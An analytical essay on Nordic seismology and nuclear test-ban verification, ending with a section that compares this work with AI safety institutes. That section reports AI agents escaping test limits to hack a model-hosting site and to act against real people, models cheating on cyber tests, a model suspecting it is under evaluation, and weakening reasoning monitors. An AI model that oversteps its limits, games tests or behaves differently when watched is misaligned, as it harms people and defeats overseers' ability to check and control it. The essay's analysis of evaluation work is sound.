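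The bottom row is probably irrelevant. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez say the site suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But a dry lake bed is not a thick body of salt like the one in Mississippi, and Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock. In such rock, a 290-tonne explosion would need a cavity about 31 metres across, scaled from the Sterling test, and builders would have to dig out some 16,000 cubic metres of stone.

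The range matters because tests of different sizes serve different purposes. The National Academies thought that explosions below 100 tons would help with safety tests and simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs. The same faint signal could come from an explosion of either size or from an earthquake.

### Satellites and a search for smaller events

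Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnels at Lop Nor taken on 26 March 2020 and on 25 June, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change but called the result inconclusive, because China could have dug the cavity before March or used another part of the very large site.

They also found a magnitude 4.1 earthquake that day, about 200 km from the site, and judged it unlikely to be connected. Kitov lists what is evidently the same event, at 10:38 Greenwich time with an mb of 3.87. It happened 80 minutes after the signal Yeaw described.

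Kitov, a seismologist who has long worked on finding events that the Vienna centre misses, reprocessed the monitoring system's data from 21 to 23 June using waveform cross-correlation. This technique compares records with those of a known earlier event. Two events at nearby locations produce waves of nearly the same shape, so a computer can recognise a repeat even when it is too weak for an ordinary detector. Kitov estimates that this lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten.

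The search used 76 earlier events as patterns and found 30 small ones around Lop Nor and the surrounding region, 12 of them on 22 June. The Vienna bulletin had listed only one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., and most were in places with a history of activity, which suggested mining and other industry. If Kitov used Greenwich time, as the monitoring system does, 09:18 falls within those hours. No analyst had checked the 30 detections, so some may be false.

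The study can neither confirm nor rule out the American claim. Kitov worked from news reports that gave only a date, and did not single out 09:18. At regional distances the method needs a pattern from an earlier event within a few kilometres, so it could easily miss an explosion where there was no suitable earlier event. The study also found that small disturbances are common in the region, and the American case would be stronger if the State Department explained how it had ruled out each ordinary cause.

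Osugi points out that nobody has announced finding xenon or other radioactive debris from June 2020. This is only weak evidence against a test, because North Korea's much larger explosion in 2009 left no trace in the air either. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had other intelligence.

### What an inspection could have found

Neither case could lead to an inspection, because the CTBT is not in force and North Korea has not signed it. If the treaty were in force, sending a team would require the votes of at least 30 members of the Executive Council.

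Inspectors would have had a good chance of settling whether North Korea conducted a nuclear test in 2010 if they had arrived within a month or two. They would have known where to look, and debris from the May 2009 test would not have confused them much. After nearly a year, fewer than one in 500 million of that test's xenon-131m atoms would have been left, so any radioactive xenon in the soil would have had to come from something recent. Inspectors can also look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock and has a half-life of 35 days. If they had found neither gas, that would not have fully cleared North Korea, since gas may stay trapped underground.

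An inspection at Lop Nor would have been harder, even in the summer of 2020. An inspection area may not be more than 50 km across in any direction, so one area could not have included both of the CTBTO's locations, let alone the test site. The United States would have had to choose a place, probably with the help of satellite images or secret intelligence, and defend the choice to the council.

By February 2026, more than five and a half years after the 2020 event, the radioactive xenon and argon-37 would have decayed away. Inspectors would have had to find the cavity and drill for debris at a site where China carried out nuclear tests until 1996. They could still have distinguished new debris from old by measuring cerium-144, a common fission product with a half-life of 285 days. Slightly less than 1 per cent of it would remain from 2020 and practically none from 1996.

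The treaty also offers gentler measures. Osugi thinks consultations between China and the United States might have cleared up the matter, and also suggests that China could give notice of large chemical explosions. That measure covers blasts of 300 tonnes or more, but an ordinary industrial blast of magnitude 2.75 would be far smaller.

More stations nearby might help most. In 1998 a single good station 700 km from India's test site lowered the maximum size of an explosion that could have gone undetected by half a magnitude unit. The United States says that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States accepts near Nevada. A State Department report of 2020 also complained that China blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute. If the charge is false, China had reason to want better data,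 although it may also have had secrets to protect that were unrelated to a forbidden test.

### When an institute cannot tell

In a statement in February 2026, NORSAR confirmed that there had been a signal at the time the Americans gave, identified the feature that looked like an explosion, and explained why that feature was not enough to prove there had been one. This gave governments grounds to reject both Yeaw's near-certainty and China's claim that the charge was completely groundless.

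The answer also protected NORSAR's reputation. The United States has paid for much of its equipment, and some people would have seen a quick endorsement as a favour to a sponsor. A quick denial would also have gone beyond the data. If seismologists one day find a better record of the event, NORSAR will have nothing to withdraw, whatever it shows. The CIA, by contrast, spent months in 1997 backing away from its first judgement on the Kara Sea.

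An open verdict puts little pressure on anyone. Four days after NORSAR's statement, Yeaw repeated the charge in Geneva and the Chinese ambassador denied it again. Either could have quoted part of NORSAR's statement in support. The Norwegian government still had to decide what to believe, because the treaty leaves that judgement to states. The government's own experts had told it that seismology alone could not settle the question.

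De Geer took the opposite risk. He committed himself to a test, a date and a yield, which gave other scientists a definite claim to check, and they found much of it weak. His claim prompted two searches of the seismic records and led to a better understanding of how small an event they can reveal. The science benefited, and Sweden suffered little harm because De Geer was arguing in a journal rather than accusing North Korea on behalf of a government. An institute that advises ministers has less freedom to be wrong, but it can still publish limits that others can test, such as NORSAR's 3 to 15 tonnes for a coupled explosion, even when nobody can tell what caused the signal.

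## How much influence the expertise gave

NORSAR's analysis of the Lop Nor signal did not change the American or Chinese government's position. That signal was unusually poor, but governments have also ignored much better evidence. Sweden and Norway clearly helped to design the monitoring system. It is harder to show that their expertise changed what the nuclear powers negotiated, whose analysis they believed or when they stopped testing.

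### Rival explanations

The scientists who ran the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) rate its influence highly. Ola Dahlman, its chairman from 1983, concluded that scientists can usefully prepare a verification system before governments negotiate, or even promise to. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), published by VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, reports this view and adds that the group helped keep the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. It also calls the group the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, which is wrong, since the group's parent conference in Geneva was negotiating a chemical weapons ban in the 1980s. The Norwegian foreign ministry supported VERTIC's research, so its assessment is not entirely independent.

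The historian Kai-Henrik Barth gives more weight to the superpowers' role. Barth (1998) writes that American and Soviet scientists in the late 1950s disagreed along national lines about what instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to handle the data. Barth's article *The Politics of Seismology* (2003) describes how the test-ban problem transformed the discipline. On this view, Swedish and Norwegian seismologists joined a field in which the United States had largely funded the instruments and the research on the main questions.

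Taking part in that field did not always bring influence. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the United States had given standard seismographs to 75 stations around the world by 1964, but it presented the network as basic research and did not tell the host countries its full surveillance purpose. Host countries unaware of that purpose could hardly use their contribution to bargain.

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler argues that an American "epistemic community", a network of specialists with shared beliefs about a problem and its solution, played a key role in creating the international practice of nuclear arms control. If so, experts in small states probably mattered most when they could persuade colleagues who had access to the American or Soviet government. Gallagher (1999), in a book on test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton, finds that American assumptions about verification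 shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. Disagreement about how much certainty a treaty needs would explain why better instruments did not end the dispute.

Other critics think that many of the doubts about verification were an excuse. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later wrote that the impossibility of verifying a complete ban was not the reason Kennedy settled for a partial one in 1963. Schmalberger quotes him as explaining that Kennedy expected the Senate to reject a complete ban. Ten years after the partial ban, the chairman of the Senate's arms control subcommittee complained in the Congressional Record that underground testing went on "unimpeded", even though experts had documented great progress in detection at hearings in 1971 and 1972.

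### Putting a test ban on the agenda

Neither Sweden nor Norway made the test ban an international issue. India did more to make it one, with Nehru's appeal of 1954 and a proposal for a United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, which according to Schmalberger passed unanimously. Sweden had a narrower success in persuading governments to study the exchange of seismic data and to keep studying it for twenty years.

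A place on the agenda also did not guarantee negotiations. The test ban was the first item on the Conference on Disarmament's agenda throughout the 1980s, but the conference did not negotiate a treaty in that decade.

In the 1960s, Sweden wanted the nuclear powers to accept a package of three treaties: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a complete test ban and an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. In a 1967 paper, described in the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, Alva Myrdal argued that the last two would stop new countries from making bombs and would also bind those that already had them. She found it "a riddle" that the great powers gave priority to the NPT instead. They went ahead with the NPT without the other two treaties, and the non-nuclear states got only a promise to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

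Brodén, Jonter and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*, go further and say that Sweden's efforts in the Geneva committee led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. This is hard to accept, because Sweden had joined the committee only the year before and the three nuclear powers negotiated the treaty among themselves in ten days in Moscow.

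### The talks of 1977 to 1980

President Carter wanted a complete ban, and in 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate one. No other country took part, although the GSE had been at work for a year. In the December 1977 round, the American delegation presented a working paper on the main elements of a treaty that all countries could join. Warnke told Carter in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)* that the delegation had spent much of the session answering detailed Soviet questions about the paper.

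The Americans judged a ban mainly by what their own monitoring could do. The U.S. State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* says that American national technical means, and Soviet efforts to evade them, would determine how small a test the United States could verify. It puts this threshold "very low" at the existing Soviet sites. Norway contributed to these means through the large array NOA, which supplied data to the US Air Force. This made Norway useful as a monitoring site but gave it no say in the talks.

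On seismology, the Americans and British wanted more than the GSE could yet agree on. The British draft paper *CTB Negotiations* describes their demand for prompt, continuous data from national stations in the United States and the Soviet Union, each with a seismometer in contact with firm rock in a deep borehole. The GSE's 1978 design offered full records only on request. The talks also prompted NORSAR's experiments with small arrays, so in this case the nuclear powers' agenda influenced Norwegian research.

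The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI* gives several reasons the talks failed: the Soviet refusal of on-site inspections, Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979, British opposition to having several seismic stations on British soil, and worsening relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* adds strong opposition within Carter's administration.

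As seismology improved, opponents of a test ban changed their argument. Kincade observed at the time, in *Banning nuclear tests*, that the emphasis had shifted from whether the United States could verify a ban to whether its weapons would remain reliable without tests. Seismologists could not answer this second objection. The shift is good evidence that detection was not the main obstacle.

In 1979 the United States proposed to set up a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. Van der Vink and Paine report that by then the United States had decided it could not supply the equipment, because of the export controls it had imposed over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

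### Shaping the system

The small states' influence was greatest over the design of the verification system. The GSE adopted much of Sweden's plan for exchanging data, the trial centre in Arlington used a Norwegian method to group signals, and Norway found the compromise over Jan Mayen. Barth's emphasis on superpower money explains the funding of much of this work better than it explains where the ideas came from.

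These states deserve credit for only part of the design. The Americans and British were asking for continuous seismic data years before the GSE adopted the idea. The small states helped turn an arrangement among three nuclear powers into one from which every country could get data.

### Whose analysis governments believed

The dispute over Soviet yields shows how a government could hear good technical advice and not follow it. In 1977 the scientific panel of the US Air Force's monitoring centre unanimously accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction for the rock beneath them. But to be sure of not underestimating their yields, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. This made legal tests near the 150-kiloton limit look like violations.

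The Reagan administration told Congress that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two. It said a test measured at 150 kilotons might be 300, which implied that the Soviet Union could safely cheat on that scale. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less. It had the same chance of being measured at 600 or more, so a government could not count on the error to hide its cheating.

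Seismologists could also reduce the uncertainty by combining independent methods. If each of Z methods is uncertain by a factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining two methods of estimating yield, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Norwegian measurements of Lg seismic waves from four Soviet tests agreed with the announced yields to within 30 per cent. The US administration claimed the same accuracy for CORRTEX, its preferred on-site method.

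In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the office's report "flawed" but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it. That June the head of the US arms control agency still told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit.

Van der Vink worked for a consortium of universities that was installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had already done so. Both therefore had reasons to defend seismology. But their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, an opponent of a complete ban who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon. CORRTEX works only for tests that the other side announces in advance, so it cannot catch secret ones. Gaffney wrote in 1988 that some officials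 saw this limitation as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX made it easier to resist demands for a complete ban.

Norwegian findings therefore counted most with people who were free to follow them, such as congressional analysts and other scientists. The problem remains, and in a talk announced by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026), Paul Richards discusses what happens when policymakers are hostile to a conclusion that the technical community strongly holds.

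### Why testing stopped

Support for a ban rose under Carter, collapsed under Reagan and recovered in the early 1990s. If better detection had driven policy, support should have grown steadily as the instruments improved. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the pause permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined. In 1986, during the pause, Soviet scientists let an American environmental group put three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Soviet tests resumed in February 1987.

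The lasting pauses began with a leak. In February 1989 two underground tests in Kazakhstan released radioactive material, and the writer Olzhas Suleimenov called a protest meeting that drew 5,000 people at two days' notice. Suleimenov won election to the Soviet parliament. Early in 1990 the government in Moscow said it would close the site within three years, and Kazakhstan closed it in August 1991. The other main steps followed quickly:

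- **October 1990:** the Soviet Union carried out its last test, on Novaya Zemlya.
- **October 1991:** Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium, which Boris Yeltsin later said Russia would observe.
- **April 1992:** France joined it.
- **September 1992:** the US Congress halted American tests until July 1993, allowed at most 15 after that, and ended them from 1997 unless another country was still testing.

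GSETT-2 is unlikely to have prompted Gorbachev's announcement four months after it ended, because its results were mixed. Local protest, the end of the Cold War and the votes of American legislators explain the timing much better. The American law also gave the negotiators in Geneva a natural deadline, the end of 1996.

Seismology probably had an indirect effect. Even van der Vink and Paine, who blame politics for most of the delay, wrote in 1993 that technical limits no longer seriously constrained a ban, as they once had. By then, members of Congress who wanted to stop testing could support a ban without much fear that Soviet tests would go undetected. Sweden and Norway had contributed to that confidence, along with many American and British scientists.

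### The Senate vote of 1999

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, with 51 votes against and 48 in favour. Approval required 67. All 44 Democrats who took a side voted for it, but only four Republicans did. A review of Sykes's memoir attributes the defeat to Republican opposition.

The opponents' two main technical arguments were that without tests the United States could not be sure its own weapons would work, and that very small or muffled tests would escape detection. Kincade had noticed the first objection under Carter. Ten days before the vote, The Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure that Russia was complying. Professional bodies of American seismologists had declared the planned monitoring adequate, but the treaty bans explosions of every size, and no network can detect the smallest ones.

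Some of these doubts seem sincere. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who had supported earlier arms treaties, said he had little confidence in the treaty's verification and enforcement and also worried about the American arsenal. Gallagher's explanation fits Lugar better than the critics' does. Two senators can accept the same seismic evidence and still vote differently if one wants near-certainty and the other is content to catch any militarily important test.

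The vote was also an imperfect test of how much the monitoring system could help the treaty. The CTBTO had not yet certified any stations, so senators were judging a network that was still mostly a plan. The network is now nearly complete, but the Senate has not voted again.

### States that relied on diplomacy

Sweden and Norway did not obviously achieve more than states that relied mainly on diplomacy:

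| State | Main means | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | seismology and a seat in Geneva | the expert group and its first design |
| Norway | arrays and processing methods | parts of the final design, widely used data |
| Ireland | a resolution at the United Nations | the start of the NPT |
| Mexico | regional diplomacy | a nuclear-free zone in Latin America |
| New Zealand | a lawsuit and protest | pressure on France to stop tests in the air |
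| India | its nuclear programme and refusal to sign | a block on the test ban's entry into force |

*Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime* (Lottaz and Iwama) traces the NPT to a proposal that Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, made at the United Nations in 1958. In 1961 the General Assembly considered an Irish resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons alongside a Swedish plan for a club of states without them. The Irish resolution passed by consensus, while the Swedish plan lacked the support of the Western allies, as *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren 2012) explains. Sweden had far more nuclear expertise than Ireland, but the nuclear powers wanted what Ireland proposed.

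Mexico led the negotiations for the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967. According to the State Department's history, Carter followed Mexico's lead and spent much of his presidency trying to bring Argentina, Brazil and Cuba fully into that treaty. During the same years, he was negotiating a test ban without Sweden. In 1982 Alva Myrdal shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles.

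Mexico did worse when it challenged the nuclear powers directly. The 1963 treaty lets a third of its members call a conference to amend it, and in 1988 Mexico and five other states proposed extending it to underground tests. The conference met in January 1991 but could not adopt the change, because the United States and Britain opposed it and each of the three original parties has a veto.

New Zealand and Australia sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout in the Pacific. France defied the court's interim order, but in 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground. The lawsuit was probably one of several reasons for the move. New Zealand also had useful seismic stations, so it is an imperfect example of a state using diplomacy without expertise.

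India's refusal to join affected the treaty more than any Nordic seismologist did, because under the 44-state rule the treaty cannot enter into force until India ratifies it. The other states insisted on this because India could build nuclear weapons, and its expertise in monitoring had little to do with their demand. Eight other countries on the list have not ratified the treaty either, so it would still not be in force even if India had ratified it.

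Norway's reputation in seismology did not protect it in other disputes. In the early 1980s, parts of the Norwegian Labour Party wanted a Nordic zone free of nuclear weapons. Kjølv Egeland of NORSAR writes in the volume by Brodén and colleagues that Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, reportedly warned the Norwegian foreign minister that such a zone would affect American support for Norway's defence.

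The comparison is rough because these states had different aims, but it suggests that diplomacy achieved most when a nuclear power already favoured the goal or had little to lose by it. Expertise had an advantage where governments had agreed on a goal and needed someone to work out the details.

### If the small states had done nothing

For governments to have adopted the treaty in September 1996 without the small states' work, four things would have to be true:

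- **The nuclear powers would have wanted a ban when they did.** This is very likely, since the protests in Kazakhstan, the end of the Cold War and the American law owed little to Nordic seismology.
- **Someone else would have supplied the science.** This is also likely. The United States had the money, the data centre and most of the experts, and Britain and Canada had arrays of their own.
- **Other governments would have trusted the result.** This is less certain. American and Soviet scientists had split along national lines in the 1950s, and a group with a Swedish chairman and a Norwegian secretary was easier to accept than an American plan. But governments also accepted the networks for sound and radioactivity without twenty years of joint trials.
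- **They would have finished in time.** This is the most doubtful. The talks lasted less than three years, and the negotiators could take over a seismic network that was already running.

Governments could have saved time by signing first and working out the technical details later, as they did with much of the verification system in Vienna. But if the talks had taken two years longer, India and Pakistan would have tested before the treaty was ready, and it would have gone to the US Senate, which rejected the actual treaty in 1999. The small states' work probably did not cause the ban, but it may have helped governments finish the treaty while they still wanted it.

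## Whether AI safety institutes can gain influence the same way

Britain set up a government institute to test advanced AI in November 2023, and about ten other countries have since set up similar ones. Nearly all of the most capable models come from companies in the United States and China. Most of the institutes therefore study a technology that other countries control, as Swedish and Norwegian seismologists did. Their governments hope that skill in measuring it will give them influence.

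### The institutes and their network

Bloomberg calls Britain's AI Security Institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). DSIT (2026), its parent department, reported that by the spring of 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models and had over 100 technical staff. NORSAR, by comparison, began with four scientists. DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million in October.

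The institute's staff measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack or help with dangerous biology, and they look for ways around the safeguards that should make it refuse such requests. They also wrote Inspect, free software for running these tests, which other national institutes use, including the American one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

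Other countries have spent less or built on existing institutions. Canada planned 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its institute, less than a tenth of Britain's rate of spending. South Korea put its institute inside an existing research laboratory, and Singapore put its own in a university. France coordinates several existing public bodies, and Japan's institute works across ministries.

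The EU's AI Act gives the European Union's AI Office a legal power that the British institute lacks, to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. But the Act covers models on the European market, so it does not guarantee access to a model before release.

In November 2024 these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

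The network has run three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part.

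Like GSETT-1, the seismologists' trial of 1984, these exercises were mainly meant to compare methods. The network held its first test in the month it was founded, whereas the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) took eight years to hold its first.

American participation is less certain. The AI Security Institute lists nine participants in the third test, every member except the United States, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts and that CAISI would continue "to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The superpowers behaved similarly in the GSE, but Swedish and Norwegian officers ran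 its meetings and wrote its reports.

### What the tests have changed

The clearest results are repairs to safeguards. Anthropic gave British and American government testers several early versions of its classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to misuse a model. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with helping to improve the system.

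The British institute also found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI had given it unusually deep access, including versions of the models without their usual refusals, and changed its products and the training of its classifiers in response to the findings. OpenAI made its fastest repair after the institute's American counterpart, CAISI, attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with a trick that takes over an AI agent. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

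Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which like to show that they cooperate, and it concerns fixes they had good reason to want. None of these cases shows an institute delaying or stopping a release. The institutes' influence so far is like that of Norway's experts at Jan Mayen, who found a solution for parties that already wanted one.

The British institute has probably had more effect on its own government. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, about the growing risks. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. The next day Burnham published the letter, called for an international agreement and announced a Cabinet committee on AI.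 He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so the institute was not his only source.

### Access by permission

Norway could record the P wave from a Soviet test without Moscow's approval, but an AI safety institute can test an unreleased model only if the company gives it access. The British AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this cooperation as voluntary.

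In September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the British institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan, a senior official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies." The official also said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

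The White House dropped the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the time between the two news reports. Jones had already reported on 9 September that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, so it went without access for at least a month.

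The short episode showed that an institute needs the consent of the company's government as well as that of the company. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had described how the administration was choosing which companies could use new models. The British institute has plenty of money from its own government but no right to access the models it needs to measure. NORSAR was in almost the opposite position. It could not have paid for its array without the United States, but once the array was running, no one could stop the seismic signals from reaching it.

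A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 4 September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. But the government wants international agreement before a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A law also wouldn't protect companies if Washington asked them not to comply.

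### Models that change and tests that they recognise

Rock carried seismic waves the same way in 1990 as in 1970, whether or not a seismometer was running, so Ringdal could use old explosions to calibrate measurements of new ones. AI models, however, change every few months and may behave differently during a test.

The British AI Security Institute published its most important finding on this subject on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Developers often monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and the reasoning it writes while it works. The institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

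If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. The 96 per cent figure does not prove that Mythos 5.2 behaved better for this reason, because a model that suspected a test in almost every conversation, including real ones, could not reserve its good behaviour for tests. It would be more useful to measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and whether its behaviour changes when it does. The finding also shows that the institute had regained early access to Anthropic's models by then.

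Tests of what a model can do have other problems. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability, meaning that a model reached the required result by a route the testers did not intend. Cheating can make a score overstate the skill being tested, while a low budget can make a score understate it. The institute warned the same month that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing the testers let it use, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A smaller institute could run the same test as the British one and get a more reassuring result only because it had less money.

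Seismologists had similar trouble with the magnitudes of small events, but they could correct the error because they knew how station readings scatter around the true value. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a model's test results relate to its behaviour elsewhere. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. It adds that attempts to read a neural network's workings are not mature enough to convince the whole field.

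Testing an AI model can also do damage, unlike recording seismic waves. In August 2026 the British institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, limited internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of this work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute handled the incident openly, but a government that wants to refuse it access now has a better argument for doing so.

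### No common question and little common data

The seismologists in Geneva all wanted to know whether an event was an explosion and how large it was, though they disagreed about much else. AI institutes study cyberattacks, biology, fraud, persuasion and loss of control, and governments have not agreed which of these matters most or what result would be unacceptable. The network has begun with evaluation methods, publishing the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* in early 2026. The paper leaves each government to decide what is safe.

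Avoiding that kind of judgement is not necessarily a weakness, and is probably why the GSE lasted. But GSE members could compare results in units that meant the same in Moscow and Stockholm, whereas a score of 60 per cent on a cyber test has no such shared meaning outside that test.

Secrecy makes comparison harder still. In 1997 anyone who doubted NORSAR's view of the Kara Sea event could ask for the records. The British institute had published only two detailed evaluations when Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* described its work. It found all 22 models vulnerable in a test that made 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, but it did not name them. Companies have a fair reason for this secrecy, since a detailed account of a weakness helps attackers until someone repairs it, but it means a foreign government must trust the results without being able to check them.

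Inspect solves part of the problem, because institutes that use the software can run the same test. Seismologists shared methods too, but they could also test them on each other's records.

### How far open-weight models help

When a company releases an open-weight model, it publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the company's permission. Ten institutes could test identical copies, publish everything and check one another's work, much as seismologists did with the records from NOA.

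The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. By testing such models, an institute without access to OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore learn roughly what those companies' models could do last summer. It would also learn what anyone in the world can now do, which matters more for defence against ordinary criminals.

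But an institute that depends on open models sees each new ability only after the leading companies have released it. It cannot influence the release either, because nobody can recall published weights. It also learns little about the safeguards of closed models, which often include separate programs that run on the company's computers. The measured gap covers only cyber ability, and companies may stop publishing weights at any time.

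Open models are probably most useful for practice. They let a small country train its own testers and show that its methods work, as Sweden did by using its Hagfors array to study Nordic and Soviet events. If a company or a larger government later offers access to closed models, the country will have people who can use it.

### What an AI agreement could check

A treaty on AI could limit how much computing goes into training a model, require tests before release, or ban certain uses. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is the best starting point for comparing such a treaty with arms control. Baker expects AI and nuclear verification to share several difficulties, such as protecting secrets, counting items with civilian uses across a whole country, and catching well-funded opponents. He concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying large-scale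 AI development would be no harder than the nuclear verification states have managed. The preparation includes affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to.

Limits on computing would be the easiest to check because large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The number of chips N is

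N = C / (p · u · t)

where C is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, p is what one chip can do per second, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, can do about 10^15 operations per second. If it reaches 40 per cent of this and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 90-day run would need:

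| Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A site that draws 450 megawatts is very hard to hide. Its substations and cooling equipment show up in satellite pictures, so a small state could find it from abroad. These visible signs are the closest equivalent in AI to the seismic waves from a nuclear test. A 4.5-megawatt site looks like many ordinary data centres and factories, yet it could carry out a training run of 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

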